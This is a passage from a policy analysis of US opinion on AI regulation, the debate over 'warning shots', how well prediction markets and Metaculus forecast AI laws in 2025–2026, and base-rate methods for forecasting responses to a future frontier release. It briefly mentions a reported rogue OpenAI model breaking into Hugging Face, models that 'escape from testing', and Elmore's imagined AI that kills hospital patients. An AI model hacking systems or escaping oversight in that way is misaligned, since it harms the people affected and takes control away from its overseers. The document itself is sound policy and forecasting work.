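Support for regulation had little room to rise. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported on 13 July, about a week before OpenAI confirmed the break-in, that 89 percent of Americans favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80 percent favoured federal power to block a risky one. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards. The questions differ, so the gap between 89 and 86 percent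 isn't evidence that support fell, but there is no sign of a surge either.

The share of Americans who see AI as a priority rose much more than support for regulating it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Support for more regulation rose only from 60 to 66 percent over the same ten months. By October, AI matched crime and taxes but remained far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

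Much of the shift in public opinion began before the events of 2026. By March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023 also found that people accepted AI less and wanted more human control after ChatGPT's release (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). News stories about the models' mistakes may have contributed, but two surveys aren't enough to separate the effect of the release from that of other events that year.

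We do not yet know how long such changes last. Interest in AI was still rising in October, less than three months after the break-in, and Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict a fall later. A poll in mid-2027 would be a better test.

Opinion on AI is also dividing by party, which makes a law harder to pass. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). That same month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Majorities in both parties still want more regulation, but Republican politicians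 face less pressure from their own voters to make it a priority.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about how much policy change to expect from smaller disasters. Optimists argue that politicians rarely act on abstract dangers, and that a visible failure would make the danger concrete, create shared urgency and make strict rules possible. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some security experts had expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that the hacking incident "should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously".

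Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is a mistake. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), she argues that most such events will be confusing. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. Rumours of murder spread, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her because she had thought for years about what a talking computer would imply. She concludes that campaigners should do the same work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming.

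In a reply to Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges points to political science research in which shocks open opportunities for change. He cites ChatGPT as an example, though not much of the resulting policy lasted. He agrees that using such moments takes groundwork but is unsure what kind. Another commenter quotes the writer Gwern, who is more pessimistic than Elmore. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact", because nothing terrible has happened yet, and one person may see a narrow escape where another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated.

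The break-in was less confusing than Elmore's hospital example, because the company responsible told the public the cause. Her point about knowing what to do next fits this case better. Within ten weeks, members of Congress had proposed a kill switch, voluntary standards, licensing-style controls and liability for developers, but no proposal had enough support to pass. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, also gives her some support. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with familiar problems such as jobs and data centres before using the break-in to introduce future catastrophes.

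In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht worries instead that a shock may lead to the wrong policy. He recalls that France saw the German threat in the 1930s and strengthened the Maginot Line, a chain of fortresses that the German army went around. He expects near-misses to attract little attention. He also thinks investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic too late, after politicians have acted on something else. The first big shock might concern deepfakes or jobs, and parties would have taken positions and written laws by the time a more relevant one came. He recommends building the ability to identify AI's role quickly and forming alliances with groups that care about other harms.

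Events in 2026 contradict parts of this. Mythos had harmed nobody when it was announced, yet it led to an executive order within 56 days. The break-in was close to a near-miss and still led to a Senate hearing. Leicht's claim that only the first shock counts also looks too strong. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created a system of peer inspections, and after Chernobyl, plant operators around the world copied it. The earlier accident therefore made the later response easier. The Option Space suggests using small AI incidents in the same way, to test procedures and prepare narrow rules for a larger crisis.

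Leicht's fear of misdirected policy has more support. Congress weakened the federal disaster agency after the 2001 attacks, and opinion in the Annenberg surveys shifted most on data centres. An administration or Congress that wants to be seen to act could easily respond to concern about data centres and leave the testing of dangerous models as it is.

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a co-author of the paper on evidence-based policy, argues that nobody needs to wait for a disaster. In his experience, concern has been growing for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people would care if they were paying attention, and that job losses or deliberate campaigns could get their attention. He also rejects the usual comparisons to oil spills and reactor accidents, because politicians could survive those, while a single AI failure might kill them along with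 everyone else. He thinks they should treat the risk as they would a possible war. One reader replied that emotion changes beliefs more than logic does, and that vivid fictional scenarios might have the same effect as a real disaster.

Some evidence supports Krueger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50 to 70 percent. The people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey measured only the immediate effect. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. A researcher's resignation did more to start the Senate talks of 2026 than the break-in did.

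His comparison with nuclear weapons gives his argument less support. He notes that governments understood the bomb's power before the first test, and that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament. They could not agree on the terms, and over the next four decades they built tens of thousands of warheads.

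## How well have forecasters predicted AI regulation?

People who argue about warning shots rarely attach a probability and a deadline to their predictions, but forecasting platforms require both. Users of these platforms have answered questions about federal AI laws, executive orders and the withdrawal of particular models, and some of those questions have closed.

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 21 cents implies roughly a 21 percent chance. Manifold runs similar markets with play money. Metaculus and the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a research organisation, ask users for probabilities and combine the answers.

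### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Outcome | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a hearing within three months | Congress held one | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% chance of a law within a year | No law | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

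This forecaster's score is the average, 0.065. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Checking this takes dozens of settled questions. Someone who gave every bill in Congress a 2 percent chance of passing would be well calibrated without distinguishing serious bills from hopeless ones.

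### Forecasts with known results

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the U.S. federal government would enact a law substantively regulating AI systems or their development before 1 January 2026 (*Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*). The last crowd forecast before the question closed was 1 percent, and Congress passed no such law. The forecast on a similar Metaculus question was 5 percent in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 1 percent by about November. Polymarket's version had 499 traders, and its Yes shares ended at a tenth of a cent, according to the data site Struct.

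Metaculus also asked whether the 2025 budget act would contain a moratorium of at least five years on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium just after the question opened, so the 0.1 percent forecast in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) required little foresight.

| Question | Forecast | When | Result | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
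| Law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | At closing | No | 0.0001 |
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5% | August 2025 | No | 0.0025 |
| AI safety bill in 2025 (Polymarket) | 0.1% | Near closing | No | 0.000001 |
| Moratorium in the budget act (Metaculus) | 0.1% | After the question opened in June 2025 | No | 0.000001 |
| If Trump wins in 2024, reporting duties for AI developers survive to the end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 15% | November 2025 | No | 0.0225 |
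| Trump orders review of AI releases by 31 May 2026 (Polymarket) | 21% | About 9 May 2026 | No | 0.0441 |
| The same before 1 June 2026 (Kalshi) | 18% | 9 May 2026 | No | 0.0324 |

The average score is about 0.015, close to a perfect 0. But every answer was No, so someone who had entered 0 percent each time would have scored 0.

The seven rows also cover only four separate outcomes, since three concern the same law, which didn't pass, and two concern the same order, which wasn't issued. If the four outcomes were independent and their true chances were 5, 0.1, 15 and 21 percent, there was about a 64 percent chance that none would happen, so four Noes are weak evidence for or against good calibration. The forecasters did avoid expecting a law after every alarming headline, but these results don't show whether they would have recognised a case in which a law did follow.

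Several open questions close around the end of 2026. In March, a Kalshi market on AI regulation becoming law stood at 32 percent, and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, on a law overriding state AI rules, stood at 24 percent. In mid-May, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 28 percent. If Congress passes no such law in the remaining weeks, those forecasts will score 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08. They would be much worse than the 2025 forecasts, partly because they date from seven to nine months before the deadline.

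### Prices before and after the news

Polymarket opened its market on federal review of new models on 4 May 2026, according to *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026). That was 27 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the same day newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order. Nobody could trade on the question there in April, when a forecast would have been most useful.

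*Astral Codex Ten*, a blog that holds a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, had already asked contestants a broader question, whether 2026 would bring a federal AI safety law or executive order. A copy of the question on Manifold stood at 37 percent in early January, with only three traders. On another Manifold copy, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, an automated trading account explained its bets in the comments. In March it put the chance at 12 percent because Trump had revoked Biden's order and wanted to override state laws. In May, after Kevin Hassett compared AI models with new medicines, it raised its estimate to 45 percent and bought Yes shares at about 31 percent. The price had already risen 12 points on the news, and by 9 May it had fallen to 26 percent.

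Kalshi's market on a review order by the end of the year was even more volatile. Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026) shows it rising from 37 to 66 percent on 5 May and falling to 48 percent the next day. Octagon's machine-written commentary cites the government's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a cause of both the rise and the fall. Traders had spent less than $2,500 on that contract by 9 May, so a few small orders could explain both moves.

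The best-documented prices are for Polymarket's market on a review order by 30 June.

| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 54¢ | Trump had called off the signing a week earlier |
| 31 May | 18¢ | No new date for the signing |
| 2 June, noon in Washington | 94¢ | Trump signed the order that day |
| 2 June, an hour later | 69¢ | Traders could see that the scheme was voluntary |
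| 3 June | Between about 20¢ and 71¢ | They disagreed about whether it counted |
| 4 June | 60¢ | They still disagreed |

Two days before the signing, the price was moving away from the right date. The version with a 31 May deadline fell to a tenth of a cent, correctly, because the signing came two days after that deadline. According to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026), the price jumped by about 50 points within an hour four more times in the 17 hours after its peak, so it must also have collapsed in between. Because of these swings, a single quoted price from a market like this is close to meaningless.

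The signing also affected Polymarket's market on an AI safety bill, even though an executive order cannot settle that market. The price fell from 28 percent in mid-May to 9 percent on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Traders may have concluded that a weak order made a law less likely. But total trading grew by only about $1,300 between the two dates, so the fall might reflect the opinion of one or two people.

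On 26 July, about a week after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in, the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent, with 820 forecasters. The two main factors listed on the page were both from June. A report that the government had asked OpenAI to stagger a release raised the odds, and the "watered down" order lowered them.

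Part of any such decline comes from the passage of time. If an event is equally likely on each remaining day, its chance of happening before a fixed deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that the previous year's questions behaved like a "linear interpolation from base rate to zero". A 26 percent chance on 9 May, with 236 days left, would shrink to 1 − 0.74<sup>158/236</sup>, or about 18 percent, by 26 July. Metaculus's forecast was 3 points higher than that. On this evidence, the June order, the directive to Anthropic and the break-in had together barely changed the forecast for the year.

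Traders did better with a narrower question that opened after an event. In mid-June Kalshi reported a 57 percent chance that Anthropic would restore access to Fable 5 before 1 July, and 75 percent before 17 July. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew its restriction. Polymarket traders were probably too quick to extrapolate from that episode. In early July they gave a 44 percent chance that the government would remove another major model from public use in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. But the department issued no such directive to OpenAI after the break-in.

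September was a harder test for forecasters because the reported Senate bill would have settled several questions at once. According to Stan, the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and made federal law override state rules. Anyone who bought Yes shares when the news broke on 14 September saw the talks stall within about two weeks.

### What counts as a requirement

The rules of each question decide whether a measure counts. The contest question needs a law or executive order that introduces "at least one new AI safety requirement" on a private developer or deployer, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting or access controls. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capability. Polymarket's bill market needs a federal statute that forbids particular systems, limits training, restricts uses or requires human oversight. Its review market needs a federal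 process for reviewing or approving public releases, but the rules do not explicitly require developers to take part.

A plain reading of the rules gives these answers for three measures from 2026.

| Question | Voluntary order, 2 June | Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Reported Senate draft, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest question: AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | No, it requires nothing of developers | Probably not, since it was a department's letter | Yes |
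| Polymarket: AI safety bill before 2027 | No, not a statute | No, not a statute | Yes |
| Polymarket: review order by 30 June | Arguable | Probably not, since it created no review process | Too late |
| Metaculus: mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | No, not mandatory | Doubtful, since a licence is not a safety check | Probably, if tests are compulsory |
| Manifold: federal law overriding state AI rules | No | No | Yes |

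The contest question required a particular kind of document with binding content. The June order met only the first requirement, and the directive met only the second. Someone who predicted in January that Washington would force a company to withdraw a leading model on safety grounds would probably get no credit, despite being right about the most dramatic federal act of the year.

Payouts in the review market could depend on one word. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the order as a voluntary framework to vet advanced systems. "Vet" suggests that the market should resolve Yes, but "voluntary" suggests No. On 9 May, Kalshi gave a 38 percent chance of an order before 1 July, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.38 if the order counts and 0.14 if it doesn't. In late June, more than three weeks after the signing, Polymarket's follow-on market with a 31 July deadline traded at 59 cents.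 The price would have been close to a dollar if traders had been sure that the June order counted.

Such disputes also occur outside AI. The law firm Steptoe describes a Kalshi market on who would perform at the Super Bowl, which drew more than $47 million in trading. The rapper Cardi B appeared during the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words without a microphone, and it was unclear whether this counted as performing.

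RAND reduced the ambiguity in its question by excluding executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, general privacy or cybersecurity laws, funding, study committees and definitions of AI. It also explained that the Take It Down Act regulates the publication of images rather than AI systems. But RAND's criteria included "prohibited uses" of AI systems, and the defence act of December 2025 barred DeepSeek from the US military, which could literally be read as a prohibited use. RAND still resolved its question as No, as did Polymarket for its 2025 bill market. A 2026 question might unexpectedly resolve as Yes because of a similar restriction on military use, even though few people would call it an AI safety law.

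Predictions that combine two claims are also hard to score. The 2025 *State of AI Report* predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would rule it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025, but it doesn't ban state laws. It tells the Justice Department to sue states over them. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* called the prediction partially resolved. Strictly, a forecast that two things will both happen is wrong if either doesn't, so it can't be partly right.

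None of these questions covers state law, so foreseeing Illinois SB 315 would not have improved a forecaster's score on any of them.

### Models that predict whether bills pass

Researchers have also used software to predict which bills become law. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) covers nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (under 4 percent) became law. The model predicted the outcome of every bill in a Congress after training only on earlier Congresses. One version used the words of the bill, and another used its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Context gave better predictions than text when a bill was new, but text did better when the model used the latest version of each bill. Combining the two always worked best.

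That order makes sense, since bills get longer and more detailed as they move through Congress. It also means a forecaster reading a bill in its first week should look at the sponsor and the committee before the wording.

Forecasters can easily score well in this field because most bills fail. If 20 of 1,000 bills become law, a forecaster who predicts that every bill will fail is right 98% of the time. If 50 of those bills are serious and 15 of the 50 pass, the same forecaster is right about only 70% of the serious ones.

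| Forecast | Share of bills called correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every bill | – | 0.2500 |
| 0% for every bill | 98% | 0.0200 |
| 2% for every bill | 98% | 0.0196 |
| 30% for the 50 serious bills, 0.5% for the rest | 98% | 0.0155 |

If a forecast below 50 percent counts as predicting failure, the last three forecasters are all 98 percent accurate, although only the last has any information about individual bills. Its Brier score is also only slightly lower than the base rate's, at 0.0155 against 0.0196. The fairest summary is the percentage improvement over the base rate's score, here about 21 percent.

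The model in *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) predicted which bills would fail much better than which would pass. Its F1 score was 0.86 for bills that the Kenyan parliament did not enact and 0.41 for bills that it did. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the real cases the model identifies. If the model wrongly predicted enactment as often as it missed an enacted bill, about six in ten of the bills it predicted would pass did not.

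Language models are also hard to test on past bills because their training data may include the outcomes. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of 10,000 randomly chosen bills would pass the House and the Senate. Some prompts told the model to use only information available up to a given date. Another asked it to complete a bill's summary, which can reveal whether the text was in its training data. If a model was trained on text reporting the votes, its score on old bills is weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

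*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that each of 99 AI policy bills becomes law. Each prompt includes the bill's summary and provisions, sometimes up to eight earlier events, and the historical rate at which US bills in the paper's data became law. In one version, eight simulated participants debate for three rounds before a final step produces the probability. The historical rate is 14 of 558, or 2.5 percent, close to the 2 percent for all bills in Congress. At that rate only two or three of the 99 bills would pass, so a single lucky guess could make one method look far better than another.

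### Forecasts years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 political experts over roughly two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that they did little better than crude baselines and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner reported that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. How accuracy declines depends on the subject. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

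Few AI questions look as far ahead as Metaculus' question on mandatory safety checks, which covers laws, regulations and executive orders until 20 January 2029, the end of Trump's term. The forecast was 35 percent in August 2025 and 25 percent by about November. At the same time, 64 forecasters gave a 70 percent chance that new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028. Such a law need not involve safety checks, but it is hard to see why it would be twice as likely as a mandatory check introduced by any route, when the safety-check question allows an extra year. Long-range questions with few forecasters can stay inconsistent for months because nobody gains much by correcting them.

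In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a more structured approach, in which about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists spent two days working through four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios varied in how fast AI advanced and how much laboratories and countries cooperated. Participants listed developments that might lead to each scenario, then policies that might influence those developments, and forecast the effects. On average, five or six people answered each question. Metaculus warned readers against treating the median forecasts as authoritative.

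One group wrote a story, as an illustration rather than a forecast, in which an incident leads to regulation. Terrorists use a GPT-5-level model to blackmail politicians in five countries, the press coverage is overwhelming, and governments negotiate a treaty against very large training runs. The story correctly had OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, but it also had China more than five years behind, which DeepSeek had disproved by January 2025.

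The workshop also defined a "moderate catastrophe" partly by the response, as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. That definition can't help anyone estimate how often disasters lead to such statements, because it excludes every disaster that didn't prompt one.

### Questions that depend on an event

None of these questions asked what governments would do if a particular kind of AI event occurred. The closest was Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), which was conditional on an election result. Its forecast was still 15 percent in November 2025, ten months after Trump revoked the order that created the reporting duty. Participants in the 2023 workshop did answer conditional questions, but about the effects of policy. They gave a 51 or 68 percent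 chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on policies for computer hardware.

A forecast that isn't conditional on an incident combines the chance of an incident with the chance of a response to it. For example, the July forecast on the contest question was 21 percent. Suppose there was an even chance of another major incident before the end of the year. Forecasters might have expected a requirement in 40 percent of cases with an incident and 2 percent of cases without one, which averages to 21. They might also have thought incidents irrelevant and expected 21 percent either way. The forecast therefore doesn't show whether they thought an incident would make a requirement more likely.

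Price changes after an event can partly distinguish between the two views, provided that the market was already open and people were trading. The Metaculus question was already open when the break-in happened, and a week later its forecast was close to what the passage of time alone would have produced.

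## How can one forecast the response to the next frontier release?

Forecasting platforms have rarely asked what governments would do after a particular kind of AI event, but anyone can write such a question and estimate the answer from past cases. In a hypothetical case, an American developer starts selling a model in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2027. The model can break into most company networks without human help. It has harmed nobody yet, but officials in Washington and Brussels are alarmed.

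### Writing the questions

Each question has to name a government, a response stage, a deadline and what counts.

| Government | Response stage | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive branch | Executive action | 28 August 2027 (180 days) | An order, rule, guidance document or formal plan on frontier models, binding or not |
| US Congress | Law enacted | 31 December 2027 (305 days) | A statute that creates a binding rule or enforcement power over advanced AI, alone or inside a larger bill |
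| European Commission | Enforcement of the AI Act | 28 August 2027 (180 days) | A decision that makes the developer change, restrict or withdraw the model, or fines it |

The last column matters as much as the deadline. Under this wording, Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 would have counted as an executive action. Requests for information do not count in the European question because the Commission sends them routinely.

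### Reference class and deadline

The next step is to count how many comparable cases led to the response. If k of n cases did, the simplest estimate is k/n, but with few cases this can give 0 or 100 percent, which is more certainty than the evidence supports. A common correction is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which adds one imaginary case with a response and one without. It gives 50 percent when there are no cases and approaches k/n as cases accumulate.

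This rate is the chance that a response ever comes. Multiplying it by the share of past responses that arrived within the time allowed gives the chance of a response by the deadline. The table applies both steps to the US federal events in the earlier table of lags. It leaves out the espionage campaign, which the earlier table covers for only 145 days. For statutes, it also leaves out Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, since Congress may still respond to them.

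| Response | Reference class | n | k | (k + 1)/(n + 2) | Share in time | Chance by deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Demonstrations, any technology | 6 | 5 | 75% | 4 of 5 | 60% |
| Executive action | AI events | 9 | 5 | 55% | 3 of 5 | 33% |
| Executive action | All events | 18 | 10 | 55% | 6 of 10 | 33% |
| Statute | AI events | 7 | 1 | 22% | 2 of 5 | 9% |
| Statute | All events | 16 | 5 | 33% | 2 of 5 | 13% |
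| Statute | Events outside AI | 9 | 4 | 45% | 2 of 5 | 18% |

For executive action, the best match is the class of demonstrations, because the hypothetical release is also a demonstration. The class includes Dolly, the edited embryos, GPT-2, ChatGPT, Mythos and the break-in, which was also an incident. It gives a starting estimate of 60 percent, while using AI events of every kind gives 33 percent, and no formula can settle which class is right. If the question required a rule that binds developers, the estimate would be (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29 percent, because only one of the five demonstrations whose first 180 days are over led to such a rule in that time. That was Mythos, which led to the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Anthropic. Clinton's order on cloning doesn't count because it bound only federal agencies.

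The five statute lags are 62, 244, 395, 480 and 1,051 days, each measured to the first relevant law even where an agency had already made a rule. All three statute rows use these lags because one AI law is too few to give a share. The forecast starts from the 13 percent for all events. If the deadline moved to 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends, four of the five laws would fall within the window and the estimate would double to 27 percent. As a rough check, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of any binding federal rule on AI within a year is 20 percent. A statute is only one way to make such a rule, so a statute estimate well above 20 percent would need a good explanation.

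The forecast should also fall as weeks pass without action. All four of the fast executive actions came within 71 days. GPT-2 and ChatGPT had led to none by day 90 and still none by day 180. If Washington has done nothing by 30 May 2027, the formula gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 percent, for the remaining three months.

Europe has almost no past responses to count. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 24 November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the year's incidents, and campaigners were still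 urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

That is one case without a binding decision, so the estimate is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. With only one case, the estimate still depends heavily on the formula's starting point of 50 percent. Adding the Italian data regulator's two orders, against OpenAI and DeepSeek, would raise it to 60 percent. But that regulator used urgent powers under a different law, so the Commission's short record is a better basis for the estimate. The example has no data on lags and so doesn't adjust for the deadline, which probably makes the 33 percent too high.

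### Adjusting for conditions

Likelihood ratios are a way to adjust for differences between the new case and the old ones. A likelihood ratio is the share of cases with a response that met some condition, divided by the share of cases without a response that met it. If a nearly finished bill was waiting in 40 percent of the cases that ended in a statute and in 20 percent of the others, the ratio is 2. The forecaster converts the probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

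All the ratios below are illustrations, since there are too few cases to measure them.

For executive action, a probability of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. A Congress controlled by the other party can summon officials to explain their inaction, which might justify a ratio of 1.5. But the government already has an early-access scheme and could apply it to the new model without issuing any new document, so the estimate also includes a ratio of 0.5. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, or 53 percent.

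The starting forecast for a statute is 13 percent, or odds of about 0.15. *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that the incoming majority wants AI rules and that the administration will strongly resist them, the two conditions that matter most. The first multiplies the odds by 3 and the second by 0.4, so the forecast rises only to 16 percent.

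The Commission's 33 percent is equivalent to odds of 0.5. Its powers escalate from requests for information, through an evaluation of the model, to an order. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who reserved restriction, withdrawal and recall for "extreme cases". The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A ratio of 0.3 reflects how hard it would be to go through these steps in 180 days. The invented model is on sale in Europe, so the legal position is clearer than after the 2026 incidents, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from testing. A ratio of 1.5 for the clearer legal position brings the odds to 0.225, a probability of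 18 percent.

The main danger in this step is counting the same evidence twice. The White House's speed in 2026 already raises the rate for demonstrations, so a forecaster should not also apply a ratio for it. A new majority and the drafts its members are circulating are largely one condition, so multiplying by a ratio for each would exaggerate the effect.

### Allowing for releases that may never come

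These forecasts assume that the release happens. A forecaster in December 2026 does not know that it will, and can use

P = 1 − exp(−λpT)

where λ is the expected number of such releases a year, p is the chance that any one of them gets the response, and T is the period in years. If releases arrive at random at rate λ and a share p of them lead to a response, then such releases arrive at rate λp. The chance of none in T years is exp(−λpT), and P is the chance of at least one.

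The ten US AI events in the table of lags span a little over ten years, which suggests a λ of about 1 a year, though three of them came between November 2025 and July 2026. Since not all ten were demonstrations, 0.5 is also defensible. The table uses one year, 2027, for T, and all three values of λ are illustrative.

| | Executive action | Federal statute | EU decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 60% | 13% | 33% |
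| Likelihood ratios | 1.5 × 0.5 | 3 × 0.4 | 0.3 × 1.5 |
| If the release happens | 53% | 16% | 18% |
| If λ = 0.5 | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| If λ = 1 | 41% | 15% | 16% |
| If λ = 2 | 65% | 27% | 30% |

The last three rows give the chance that some release in 2027 gets the response within the time allowed after it. They do not give the chance of a response by the end of 2027, because officials might respond in 2028 to a November release. The problem is worse for a statute, since an October release would leave Congress three months to act by then instead of ten. Two releases in one year would also face the same president and Congress, so the second would add less to the chance than the formula assumes.

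Congress could also pass a law without any alarming release. If the chance of that were 8 percent, again for illustration, the total chance of a law at λ = 1 would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.85, or 22 percent.

### Windows on a schedule and windows opened by chance

*Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) sorts Kingdon's policy windows into four types. Routine windows open on a schedule, as with elections and budgets. Discretionary windows open when a politician chooses to take up an issue. Spillover windows open for an issue when a related one is already under discussion, and random windows follow accidents and crises. Howlett expected the most institutionalised types to be the most frequent.

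He tested this on how often Canadian MPs mentioned six issues, including acid rain, capital punishment and the nuclear industry, between 1977 and 1992. Mentions of all six followed regular cycles, which purely random attention would not produce. They also rose with throne speeches, which open a session of Parliament, though the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.22). Attention spilled over strongly between Native affairs and the constitution, but not between drugs and capital punishment. News coverage clearly led parliamentary mentions only on capital punishment, by about two months.

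Howlett found no evidence of random windows and concluded that they are rare, though he warned that six cases are few. His test may also have been unable to detect them, because a regular cycle can hide an occasional spike and Parliament's calendar produces cycles whatever its members are discussing. He measured discussion rather than laws. The study is better evidence that scheduled windows exist than that accidents do not matter.

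Although the developer picks the date of a frontier release, the policy window it opens is unscheduled from the government's point of view. Whether the release leads to law may depend on which scheduled window comes next.

| Date | Scheduled event |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins, and all unpassed bills have expired |
| 12 January to 31 May 2027 | Texas holds its only regular legislative session until 2029 |
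| 31 May 2027 | Illinois's spring session is due to end |
| About June 2027 | Congressional committees write the next defence bill |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Act's duties reach general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| September and October 2027 | California's governor decides on the year's last bills |
| 1 October 2027 | The US fiscal year begins, and spending bills are due |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply |
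| December 2027 | Congress usually finishes the defence bill |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products begin to apply |

The defence bill is the most useful of these for a federal forecast because it includes so many unrelated provisions. The bill passed in December 2025 included survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). The next year's bill cleared the House Armed Services Committee on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026) and passed the House in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). If 2027 follows the same calendar, supporters of a clause prompted by a March release would have three months to add it to the committee texts. After a July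 release, they would have to add it on the floor or in the final negotiations.

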